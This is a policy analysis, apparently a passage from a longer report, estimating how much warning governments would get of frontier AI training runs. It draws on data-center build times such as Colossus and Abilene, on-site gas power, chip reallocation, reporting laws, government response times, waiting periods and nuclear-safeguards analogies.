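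Modern optical cables can carry this much data, though a company may need to build or lease routes. Distance is a smaller problem, since light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through a cable. Developers can let the sites exchange results less often, but the model may then learn less from the same amount of computation.

Failures are harder to deal with. One failure can stop a whole synchronous run, and more sites mean more things that can fail, including the connections between them. @Scale warns that a large outage in one region could interrupt training throughout a megaregion, because the sites also share storage. Protecting against this requires spare AI chips, which are expensive.

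The chips should also be of the same kind, or at least of similar speed. Anthropic uses New Carlisle, with 818,000 H100e, and Colossus 1, with about 300,000. Together they could perform nearly 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, but New Carlisle has Amazon's Trainium chips and Colossus 1 has Nvidia's. Anthropic trains and runs its models on both kinds, but synchronizing them in one run would be much harder than using each for a separate job.

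A run that needs 1.2 million H100e could use four linked sites of 300,000 each, and each site would look too small on its own. New cable routes may appear in permits or contracts, but internet companies lay cables for many reasons. Power meters might provide better evidence if a regulator had them at every site, since power use should rise and fall in the same rhythm wherever chips are working on the same synchronous run.

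### Going from 20 to 60 percent

Suppose a developer has 2 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Its largest training run normally uses 20 percent of them for three months. That would be 5 percent of a year's compute, or a tenth of the research half, which is close to what Denain and Wu found for OpenAI. The developer now decides to use 60 percent, or 1.2 million H100e, for a single run. At 40 percent utilisation, 90 days of training would give

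1,200,000 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 7.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

This is about 15 times Grok 4's training compute and three times the 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP that the developer would get from its usual 20 percent. If its largest runs grew fivefold a year, a threefold increase would take about eight months.

The extra 800,000 H100e have to come from other work. If the developer divides its compute evenly between research and customers, stopping every experiment would free 600,000. It would have to take the other 200,000 from the capacity that serves customers, reducing that capacity by a fifth. A developer that uses 60% of its compute for research, as Anthropic does, could leave customer capacity unchanged, but only by stopping all other research for three months.

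At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, 90 days on the extra chips are worth $2.6 billion to $5.2 billion. The chips taken from customers account for $650 million to $1.3 billion of that. Anthropic's 2025 figures imply about $1.67 of revenue for every dollar spent on compute for customers, so the developer might lose $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion in sales. That is a high price, but a company that expected a decisive lead over its competitors might pay it.

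The developer would probably have to link several sites, because among the largest sites in Epoch AI's data, only Colossus 2 has more than 1.2 million H100e, and three companies share it. If the developer has different kinds of chips or its network is too slow, the run will be smaller or take longer to prepare. Preparation might take months, but most of it would be work on software and network equipment inside existing buildings.

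Outsiders would get almost no notice, because the developer needs no new permit, grid connection or chip order. The first public trace might be tighter usage limits for customers around the day the run starts, and a developer that took chips only from research might leave no trace. With no notice and a nine-month response time, usable warning is minus nine months, and the government would be ready to act six months after the run had ended.

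If the developer rented 200,000 H100e to avoid taking capacity from its customers, the lease might become public before the run began. If it were announced a month before delivery, as at Colossus 1, usable warning would improve to minus eight months.

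## Faster construction and on-site power

A developer that does need a new site can still leave regulators little notice by building it quickly, and it has a financial reason to do so. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, models the finances of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. For the United States, it estimates that a year's delay costs the owner about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the site's lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. An owner should therefore be willing to pay twice the usual price for power that comes a year sooner.

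Builders have found several ways to avoid the slowest steps.

| Method | What it replaces | Documented time | Main limits | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-made modules | assembly on site | three months for a module, nine for a site, according to sellers | power, number of modules | rows of containers |
| Tents | permanent halls | unclear; some at Meta's Prometheus waited about three months for power | power | building permits, the tents themselves |
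| Existing factory or warehouse | clearing, foundations and roof | four months at Colossus 1, under eight at Colossus 2 | few large buildings near power | property sale, new chillers |
| On-site gas power | waiting for the grid | 13 months on average, compared with 25 for grid sites | turbines, gas supply | turbines, air permits, suppliers' reports |

### Modules from a factory

On a conventional site, crews finish the hall before they install most of the electrical and cooling equipment. With modules, a factory assembles and tests this equipment while crews prepare the site. If site work takes four months and assembly takes six, doing both at once takes six months instead of ten, plus the time to connect the modules.

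Crusoe, the builder of the Abilene campus, makes modules called Spark at a factory in Colorado. According to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, each is the size of a shipping container, provides about a megawatt, and arrives with power equipment, cooling and chip racks installed. Crusoe can deploy them in as little as three months. Giga Energy sells 45-foot pods that contain the power and cooling equipment but not the computers. It says a site built from pods needs 30 to 40 electricians for three to four months, while a traditional site might need 400 to 500. Giga builds a whole site in nine months, according to Eusterman (2026), *How Giga builds AI-ready data centers in 9 months*.

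These are sellers' claims, and a module that arrives in three months still can't run without power. Size also limits the use of modules. A 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 13 MW, or 13 Spark modules, but a campus like Abilene would need more than 800. Ambition Capital expects gigawatt sites to keep using solid buildings for security and weather protection. Modules are therefore most practical for runs near the legal thresholds, which developers can usually do in existing data centers anyway.

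A modular site is also less conspicuous during construction, because fewer people work there, and for less time. The finished modules stand in the open, but backup generators come in similar boxes, so an analyst could confuse the two. Orders at the module factory would show that demand is growing, but not where the modules will go.

### Power without the grid

On-site power can save about a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues measured the time from announcement or land clearing to first operation at 20 American sites in Epoch AI's data. Sites that relied mainly on their own power took 13 months on average, compared with 25 for those that relied on the grid. The researchers doubt that future projects will be as fast, because Epoch's list may overrepresent unusually quick ones and grid queues have grown. They therefore estimate 18 months for future sites with on-site power and 30 for those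 on the grid.

The gap is 12 months either way, but on-site power may not explain all of it. A company willing to buy its own turbines is probably also rushing the rest of the project.

Gas turbines are the best-known option. Developers can also use piston engines that run on gas, or fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) say their firm, SemiAnalysis, follows more than 30 suppliers of such equipment. A developer who can't wait years for a large turbine from GE Vernova can combine many smaller machines or rent them.

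Batteries help, but they only store electricity. SpaceX is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of them at Colossus 2, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). The site now has about 1,246 MW of IT power. With Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 for cooling and other overhead, it needs about 1.7 GW at full power, so the batteries could run it for just under three and a half hours. They can cover a turbine failure or smooth out the power swings of synchronous training. If they smooth out the swings, a regulator trying to recognize training by them would have to put the meter between the batteries and the chips.

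Many more sites will probably generate their own power. Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells, expects 38 percent of data centers to generate at least some of their power on-site by 2030. SemiAnalysis forecasts more than 40 GW of such data centers by 2028.

A site with its own power may never appear in a grid queue, or may join one only after it has opened. But it needs a gas supply and usually an air permit, and its turbines are easy to see. The Federation of American Scientists identifies them in satellite images by their exhaust stacks, which look like circles from above.

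### Colossus 1

xAI combined several of these shortcuts at Colossus 1, which it set up in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. It had first tried to arrange capacity for its Grok 3 model with Oracle's cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, then bought its own chips to save time. The existing building spared xAI the clearing, the foundations and the roof.

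xAI finished the job in 122 days. Epoch AI's data show 25,000 H100e running on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September. If the 122 days ended on 2 September, they began on 3 May. The full lead time was probably longer. A purchase of this size normally takes about half a year, so xAI must have ordered the chips before May or received priority from Nvidia.

The local utility could not supply the whole site at first. A map it published on 9 July 2024 shows an existing 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one. In May 2025 the utility said xAI was receiving 150 MW and would probably get another 150 MW that fall. But according to Epoch AI, the site already had 278 MW of IT power in February 2025. With the usual allowance for cooling, that comes to about 390 MW, or 240 MW more than the grid provided.

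Rented gas turbines can explain the difference. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that Colossus 1 had about 240 MW of turbines rented from Solaris.

Sources disagree about what permits xAI had for its turbines. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI got permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that it ran turbines before it had formal air permits. Either way, xAI went well beyond what the authorities had approved. On 31 March 2025, a photographer on a flight arranged to check the site found 35 turbines. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

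By the time of the flight, 100,000 H100e had been running for almost seven months. The photographs helped residents get the turbines removed, but an official who waited for the permits before expecting a training run would have missed its start.

### Colossus 2

xAI repeated the method on a larger scale. On 7 March 2025 it bought a warehouse of about a million square feet in Memphis, along with 100 acres of neighboring land. By 22 August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues could count 119 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 MW.

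The claim that xAI built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at Abilene overstates xAI's speed, because it counts chillers rather than running chips. Epoch AI dates the first 278,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus 2 to 19 October, almost eight months after work began. By Epoch's dates, Abilene's first building took 16 months, so xAI was about twice as fast.

Memphis residents had objected to the turbines at Colossus 1, and the local chamber of commerce said in May that Colossus 2 would have none in the city. xAI instead bought a disused power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi regulators let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit. By September 2025, seven 35 MW turbines were running.

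Solaris, which trades on the New York Stock Exchange, reports its total orders to investors. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that xAI accounted for 1,140 MW of the 1,700 MW on order, so an outsider could tell that xAI was planning a site of about a gigawatt. Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. But the Southaven plant grew from 27 turbines in February 2026 to 69 in July, which together could supply over 1.2 GW. Some of the turbines may have come from other suppliers, but a regulator who relied on Solaris's date would have expected that much power almost a year too late.

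### When an outsider could have known

Dated reports show how much notice each trace gave. For Colossus 2, the last column gives the time until 19 October 2025. Epoch's data show no chips running there on 8 September, so the actual start could have been up to six weeks earlier.

| Date | What an outsider could learn | Time until chips ran |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2024 | the utility plans a 150 MW substation for Colossus 1 | 33 days to 25,000 H100e, 55 days to 100,000 |
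| 7 March 2025 | xAI buys the warehouse for Colossus 2 | 226 days |
| May 2025 | the chamber of commerce discusses power for Colossus 2 | about 5 months |
| July 2025 | Musk posts about the first racks | about 3 months |
| 22 August 2025 | satellite images show 119 chillers | 58 days |
| 16 September 2025 | SemiAnalysis publishes its report | 33 days |

An outsider may have heard of Colossus 1 before the utility drew its map, but even someone who knew of the project on its first day would have had only four months until 100,000 H100e were running. The government in the earlier example needs nine months. At Colossus 2, an official who understood the significance of the warehouse sale on the day it happened would still have been about a month and a half late.

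The later stages of Colossus 2 came with more notice. The SemiAnalysis report of September 2025 described the turbine orders and the room for expansion. The site reached 946 MW of IT power nine months later, on 15 June 2026. A government that started its response on the day of the report would have finished just in time for a training run that needed the larger site.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since built faster. In March 2026 it began building a new hall, now known as MiniHard, at Colossus 2. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that it took about five months and that a hall on a neighboring plot in Mississippi will take about four. SemiAnalysis told its paying customers about MiniHard on 23 June, perhaps two months before the building was finished. The first two Colossus sites owed much of their speed to existing buildings, but MiniHard was new construction, so a company with enough money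 and its own power can build very quickly without first finding an empty factory.

### SpaceX's plan for 2027

SpaceX wants to apply this speed to a much larger program. In August 2026, Musk told investors that he was aiming for 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. He expected about a quarter of it to be late, leaving 15 GW on time. He expected chips to be slower, with computing capacity "closer to 10 GW than 5 GW." SpaceX had 1.4 GW at the end of June and expected to pass 2 GW by the end of the year.

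By October, Musk was more optimistic, saying on an earnings call that SpaceX could add about 10 GW on land in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity*, 2026). Two weeks later, Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that the plan had grown to about 13 GW. The two figures may describe the same plan, since Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* adds the 10 GW to an existing 3 GW.

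In early November, SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction at several sites. SemiAnalysis had identified sites for more than 9 GW, including land at Colossus 2 and at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket base in Texas. Based on a recording of SpaceX representatives talking to county officials, it also expects a data center at a chip factory that Musk plans in Grimes County, Texas. SpaceX had lined up just over 8 GW of power for those 9 GW, and it often finds a site's power supply only after construction has started.

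SemiAnalysis believes the plan is feasible, and Tom's Hardware thinks it could work if everything goes right. Morgan Stanley expects less, projecting about 8 GW in 2028 and 16 GW by 2030, according to NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*. In *SpaceX Tesla AI Buildout Looking Super Risky*, the investment newsletter Beyond The Hype (2026) doubts that there will be enough customers. It expects Google and Anthropic to use their 90-day exit clauses by the end of 2027, and estimates that Grok itself needs only a few hundred megawatts to serve its users.

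Money and chips are further obstacles. SemiAnalysis assumes $50 billion per gigawatt, so 10 GW would cost $500 billion. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and would have to spend about eight times as fast to reach that total in a year. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, 10 GW of IT power would run about 12 million H100e, which is a fifth to a quarter of the cautious ceiling for a year's world production. Newer chips would raise both the number of H100e and the ceiling.

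SpaceX will therefore probably miss 10 GW, but even 5 GW would be about six times Abilene's IT power. Construction time alone doesn't rule out the full 10 GW. If a site takes 16 months to build, as Abilene's first building did, work had to begin by the end of August 2026 for it to open in 2027, but if SpaceX can build a hall in five months, it can start as late as the end of July 2027. So even if an analyst finds only 3.6 GW under construction today, the rest could still open next year.

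### Does ten times the compute take another year?

Edelman and Ho predicted in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute would add about a year to lead times, which can now be tested against the record of these sites. They argued that longer lead times would slow growth because investors would wait for the returns on each expansion before paying for the next. At the pace of growth in 2025, a developer would have had a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but they thought longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

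The table gives the time from the start of work until each amount of compute was running.

| Site and stage | H100e | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first stage | 100,000 | 4 |
| Colossus 2, first stage | 278,000 | under 8 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1.1 million | 15.5 |
| Abilene, first building | 127,000 | 16 |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | 1.02 million | 29 |

These sites fit the first half of the prediction well. Between the first stage of Colossus 1 and the June 2026 stage of Colossus 2, xAI's compute grew elevenfold and the time needed grew by 11.5 months. At Abilene, an eightfold increase in compute added 13 months. However, xAI had 1.1 million H100e running in slightly less time than Abilene took to reach its first 127,000. The builder and the power source can matter more to a regulator than the size of the site.

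Build times also vary widely among sites of similar size. Epoch AI's estimates of the time from land clearing to 1 GW of facility power ranged from just over one year to about 3.6 years. This spread of about two and a half years is larger than the effect Edelman and Ho expected from a tenfold difference in compute. The shortest estimate, for Colossus 2, was partly a forecast, and the site actually took up to 15.5 months. Epoch AI (2025) reported that a gigawatt site can take two years or less.

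The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared in the data on finished sites. In Epoch AI's data, the record for power at a single site still doubles every ten months, and the record for compute every seven. An earlier Epoch AI study of AI supercomputers found that power doubled every 13 months, so growth in power may have sped up, though the two studies count different things and the newer one includes only six records. Chip sales have also kept growing 2.5-fold a year, although Epoch AI notes that they grew faster in 2023.

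A slowdown may still be coming. Epoch AI expects three sites to set power records in 2028: Hyperion, an expanded New Carlisle, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Each would have about half the power that the trend predicts. In a line fitted to all the projected records, power doubles every 20 months instead of every ten.

Epoch cautions that this is weak evidence, and fast construction makes it weaker. Its data include a site only once construction has begun. A campus that opens in early 2028 after a long build would already be included, but a hall that opens the same day after five months of construction would not. The projections for 2028 therefore probably leave out some of the fastest builders' capacity.

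These sites also only partly test Edelman and Ho's forecast, which was about a developer's total compute and measured lead time from planning a new model to releasing it. Edelman and Ho listed ways the forecast could fail, including builders as fast as xAI and companies that apply for permits before they have funding. They also acknowledged that the effect might be about half as large as they estimated. So far, larger sites have taken longer, but companies have kept growing by paying for speed and building several sites at once.

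### Differences between countries

American construction is fast by international standards. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a 100 MW site takes to start operating in each of ten countries.

| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

Estimates for most of the other countries fall between two and three years. The American figure is the average of 18 months with on-site power and 30 with the grid, so few projects will take 24 months. The count also leaves out early planning and land permits, which are often confidential. The researchers have moderate to high confidence in the American estimate and less in the others, for which they had few comparable projects. For India's grid, for example, they relied mostly on two projects by the company Colt in Mumbai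 and Chennai, each with a timeline of about three and a half years. Colt finished one in 2024 and was still working on the other.

Comparing 13 months for Abilene's first phase with six years for Colt's site in Mumbai overstates the difference in construction time. The six years start when Colt bought the land, long before construction began. The 13 months appear to end with the first chips in June 2025, three months before the date when Epoch AI considers the first building fully operational.

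The order of the countries is more reliable than the numbers. Germany's grid is among the most congested in Europe, and some developers are reportedly choosing Belgium instead. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building large AI sites with public support, but a year later nobody had started construction. The ranking can change quickly, however. The estimate for the Emirates does not account for the recent war between the United States and Iran, though the researchers considered scenarios in which the war delays projects by six months or a year.

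Regulators would get the most notice in countries where companies build few data centers. If responding takes nine months, a German government that heard of an average project at its start would have 33 months of usable warning, while an American one would have nine months for a site with its own power. Yet the United States has about three quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute. Governments that want more data centers are also trying to shorten lead times, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster permits, quicker grid connections and more on-site power.

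### Which lead times have shortened

Construction time has shortened the most. xAI and SpaceX have gone from land or an empty shell to a working site in four to eight months, compared with 16 months for Abilene's first building. Few other companies have matched that, and SpaceX accepts costs that others might not. It is trying to buy hundreds of homes near its Memphis sites, partly to settle noise complaints and partly to house construction workers.

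Companies that generate their own power wait less for it, but grid connections and deliveries of the largest turbines and transformers have not become faster. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, suppliers may be slow to expand because, at normal profit margins, a new factory for such equipment pays off only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Small turbines and rented ones may also run short as more developers look for them.

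The largest campuses are not clearly being built faster. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion in 2028, at least a year earlier than Meta first planned. But in late 2025 it forecast that Fairwater in Wisconsin would be complete by September 2027, and it now expects May 2028. Part of that delay may reflect a change in Microsoft's plans.

Chip lead times have not shortened. A new fab still takes years to build, and memory for AI chips is likely to stay scarce through 2027. If a data hall takes five months to build and a large chip order takes six or more to arrive, chips become the slowest step again. The earliest sign of a new site would then be a chip order that only Nvidia and the buyer know about.

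SpaceX also plans to build more power and cooling than it has chips for, because the chips cost far more than the rest of the site. If it ended 2027 with 15 GW of power and 10 GW of chips, it would have room for another 5 GW of chips, or about 6 million H100e at Abilene's ratio. Analysts would already have counted the turbines and chillers, perhaps months earlier, and SpaceX would only have to install the chips. CoreWeave has installed more than 50,000 chips within weeks.

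## Reporting rules and the time governments need to act

A government that relies on satellite images and company filings will often learn too late about a data center that is built quickly, and it may never learn that a developer has moved its own chips to a new training run. Governments could address this directly by requiring companies to report their plans. The United States began doing so in 2023 and stopped in 2025. Europe requires such reports for models, but not for the data centers that train them.

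### The American duties of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order required companies that were training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power.

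At 8-bit precision, 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second is about 50,500 H100e. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of that size would complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days. A developer willing to wait 90 days would need only 16,000 H100e. The duty to report runs therefore mattered more than the duty to report clusters, because a developer could have done a reportable run on a cluster too small to be reportable.

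The order didn't say how far ahead companies had to report. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports on every such run or cluster that a company was working on or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

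These reports would have given three to six months of notice of a run that a company planned well in advance. A run due to start five months after a report would be included in it, but one due just over six months after would not appear until the next report, about three months before the start. If a company decided on a run just after filing and began within weeks, it would not have to report the run until it was under way.

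President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalized its rule. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development.

### European and state rules

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They must do so within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or they know that it will. The Act's preamble notes that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. If a company sets aside the chips three months before a run and notifies the Commission two weeks later, the Commission has about eleven weeks' notice before the run starts.

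But the company can start before the Commission answers. The deadline may also be too long to help if the company decides late, because the largest site could finish a run of that size within hours.

European energy rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their size and electricity use by 15 May each year, for the previous calendar year. A site that opened in January 2026 will first report a year's figures in May 2027, 16 months after it opened, which is too late to warn of new construction. But any site large enough for a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is far above the reporting threshold, so officials could use the reports to list existing buildings that a developer might convert.

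A US attempt to require energy reporting failed within weeks. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, ordered cryptocurrency miners to answer an emergency survey about their electricity use. An industry group and the mining company Riot sued on 22 February, and a judge halted the survey the next day. A week later the agency agreed to drop it and destroy the answers it had received. The miners mainly objected that the agency had skipped the usual public comment period, so the survey might have survived if the agency had followed the slower procedure.

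Several states regulate AI developers directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists three transparency laws that his company supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recent state laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, but they don't have to announce a training run or a cluster beforehand.

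### The White House accord and Congress

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. None of these commitments requires companies to tell the government about a planned cluster or run. The White House is considering making the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), but requiring companies to hire auditors would still not give officials the auditors' information.

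Outside evaluators could become a good source of warning if they had to report what they learned. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would place evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could hear of a plan to move chips to a larger run while the company was still discussing it, when satellite images and permit searches could not reveal it.

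*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the bills that Amodei supports as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. All three deal with exports of chips or chipmaking machines, not with early warning of training runs. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 comes closer to giving such warning. It would make developers submit models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to federal testing, but only before release, by which time the training run is over.

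Anthropic's June 2026 proposal has a similar gap. It would require a risk report at least every six months and reports of serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A developer could start and finish a 90-day training run between two risk reports.

### How long governments take

The nine-month response time in the earlier examples was an assumption. Real cases show how long individual steps can take.

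| What the government had to do | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Make a federal reporting rule | AI runs and clusters, 2023–2025 | unfinished after almost 15 months |
| Change grid operators' rules | FERC's large-load proceeding | 8 months to an order, 13 to new proposals |
| Pass a state law | California's SB 53 | about 12 months from introduction to taking effect |
| Collect facts about known projects | Texas data center audit | about 4 months |
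| Stop work that lacked a permit | gas generators in Covington, Georgia | about a month after the first photographs |
| Impose a licence under existing law | Nvidia's H20 chip, April 2025 | immediate, once officials had decided |
| Get an emergency court order | Microsoft's purchase of Activision | 1 day after the request |
| Agree with another state | New START nuclear treaty | about a year to sign, 10 more months to take effect |

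The fast cases all depended on earlier work. The Federal Trade Commission had known about Microsoft's plan to buy the games company Activision for almost 17 months when it asked a court to block the purchase on 12 June 2023. It got a temporary order the next day but still lost four weeks later, when the judge refused a longer injunction. A regulator that rushed to court to stop a training run could easily lose too, especially if no law defined what made the run unacceptable.

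Judging from these cases, a government with a reporting law and trained staff might need four months: one for the company to answer questions, two to assess the plan, and one to issue an order and defend it in court. The two months for assessment are a guess. A government with legal powers but no regular reports would need about four more months to find out who is building what, as Texas did, for a total of eight, close to the nine assumed so far. A government without a law would have to pass one first, and at California's speed it would need about 16 months in all.

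Even 16 months may be optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, finds that most of what the system would need has yet to be built, including measurement methods and organizations to carry out the assessments. Congress could pass a law before any organization is ready to do this work.

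### Usable warning in three cases

The table applies the formula for usable warning to a gigawatt campus built like Abilene, a site built as fast as Colossus 1, and a developer that moves existing chips. Notice is the time until the first building can start training, and all figures are in months.

| Case | Notice | Usable warning, 4-month response | 9-month response | 16-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
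| New gigawatt campus | 16 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Colossus-speed build | 4 | 0 | −5 | −12 |
| Existing chips | 0 | −4 | −9 | −16 |

These are best cases, because they assume that an official understands the first trace on the day it appears. Even so, a fairly slow government would have time to act only in the case of the conventional campus. With existing chips, a government that takes four months to respond would be ready a month after a 90-day run ended.

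The 2024 reporting proposal would have helped most with training runs on existing chips. Three to six months of notice would improve the prepared government's usable warning from minus four months to between minus one and plus two months. Better satellite images would not change the warning time in this case.

### Making companies wait

A law can also fix the notice period by forbidding companies to go ahead until a set time after they report. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days, and officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. With a similar rule for training runs, the usable warning would be the length of the wait minus the government's response time, however quickly the company could build.

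Amodei's November 2026 proposal would start the wait later, once a new frontier model exists. For the next 60 to 90 days, companies could not use that model to help build its successors. The wait would not delay the model's own training, and it is one to two months shorter than the four months a prepared government might need.

Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one, and says the company may lengthen the wait. Fourteen days is less than half the time the 2024 proposal gave companies just to answer questions. It might be enough time to get an emergency court order if evaluators were already inside the company.

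AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer gap. Its best guess is that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. That would match the slower government's response time, but it would burden developers far more, since they would have to work with models several months out of date.

Amodei's essay also shows how little outsiders normally learn about the timing of a run. He disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay gave readers one to two months of notice of a run that they would otherwise have learned about after it was due to start. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems, so even a delay of weeks can be useful to a company that knows what it wants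 to do.

Companies could agree on waiting periods faster than legislatures can pass them. Amodei says policy moves slowly compared with AI, especially legislation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the signatories ask developers to negotiate a common framework for pacing, with independent checks, citing the speed of AI progress. They don't want this to replace government action. However, any company could quickly leave an agreement among competitors.

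### Deadlines in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets its deadlines by estimating how long a state would need to turn a given material into the core of a bomb, and aims to detect missing material within a similar time. Plutonium metal would take about 7 to 10 days to convert, plutonium in spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium up to a year. The corresponding detection goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium.

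A regulator could rank computing capacity in the same way. Installed chips are closest to use, an equipped hall still waiting for chips is weeks or months away, and cleared land is usually further off. The deadline for installed chips would have to depend on the size of the site. Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about ten days, so inspectors would have to check at least that often to catch one in progress. At a site with 160,000 H100e, a check every 90 days would be enough.

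The IAEA also changed its rules to get earlier notice of new nuclear plants, and the same reasoning applies to data centers. States used to send it a plant's design 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since 1992 it has asked for the design as soon as a state decides to build. For a campus like Abilene, the old rule would give six months of notice and the newer one at least 16. For a data center built as fast as Colossus, either rule would give little more than four months, because the company decides to build so late.

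Chemistry determines how long it takes to turn plutonium into metal, and that time hardly changes. But the time a developer needs for a given training run falls whenever it installs more chips, so a detection deadline that was short enough last year may be too long now.

### A response window that shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect for two countries that agree to pause frontier AI when one leads the other by six months. During the pause, both stop improving their models but continue safety research and keep adding computing power. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long the follower, if it secretly resumed work, would need to reach the leader's frozen level.

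The follower catches up through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. In the simplest version of the model,

**catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ**

Here *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower learns less each month as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy, so a follower six months behind can need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. From those two figures, δ is about 0.13 and δ*G* ÷ *a* is about 3.9.

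Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. After one year of the pause, 3.9 becomes 1.95 and the formula gives 8.2 months. After two years, it gives 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. The leader is as far ahead as when the pause began but has less than half the time to react.

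If the leading country needed nine months to detect a breach and restart research, it would be too late from about the eleventh month of the pause. If it needed only four months, it would still be in time after two years. Gan points out that a fixed standard, such as finding any breach within a year, can work at the start of an agreement and fail later.

In the main example of Gan's model, monitoring becomes too expensive for the two countries to keep agreeing to it after 18.9 months, when catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. If restarting takes two months instead of being immediate, that point comes at 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to 31.8 months. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up even at the start, and the agreement never works at the baseline cost.

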